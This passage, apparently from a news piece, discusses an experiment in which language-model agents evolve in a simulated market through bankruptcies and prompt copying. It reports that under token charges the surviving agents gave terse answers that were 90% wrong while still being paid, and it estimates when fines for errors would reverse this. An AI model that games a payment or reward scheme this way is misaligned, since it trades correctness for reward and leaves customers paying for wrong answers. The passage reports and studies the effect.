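The experiment shows that a population of language model agents can adapt within 25 rounds if unsuccessful agents disappear and successful prompts are copied with changes. It doesn't show that real markets work this way, because the researchers imposed both the bankruptcies and the copying. They also used only one model and one type of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds after a pilot.

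The market with token charges was also unusual in that customers paid in full for wrong answers. By the end, 90% of answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges agents for errors as well as tokens.

Their results allow a rough prediction for such a market. At the end of the runs with fines, the average agent wrote 283 more tokens and made 84 fewer errors per 100 answers than the average agent at the end of the runs with token charges. If both charges and fines applied, the more accurate agent would pay 283 units more per round for tokens but 420 less in fines, so selection should favour it. This assumes that customers notice every error. If they noticed fewer than about two thirds, the expected savings in fines would no longer cover the extra tokens, and the silent calculators would have the advantage again.
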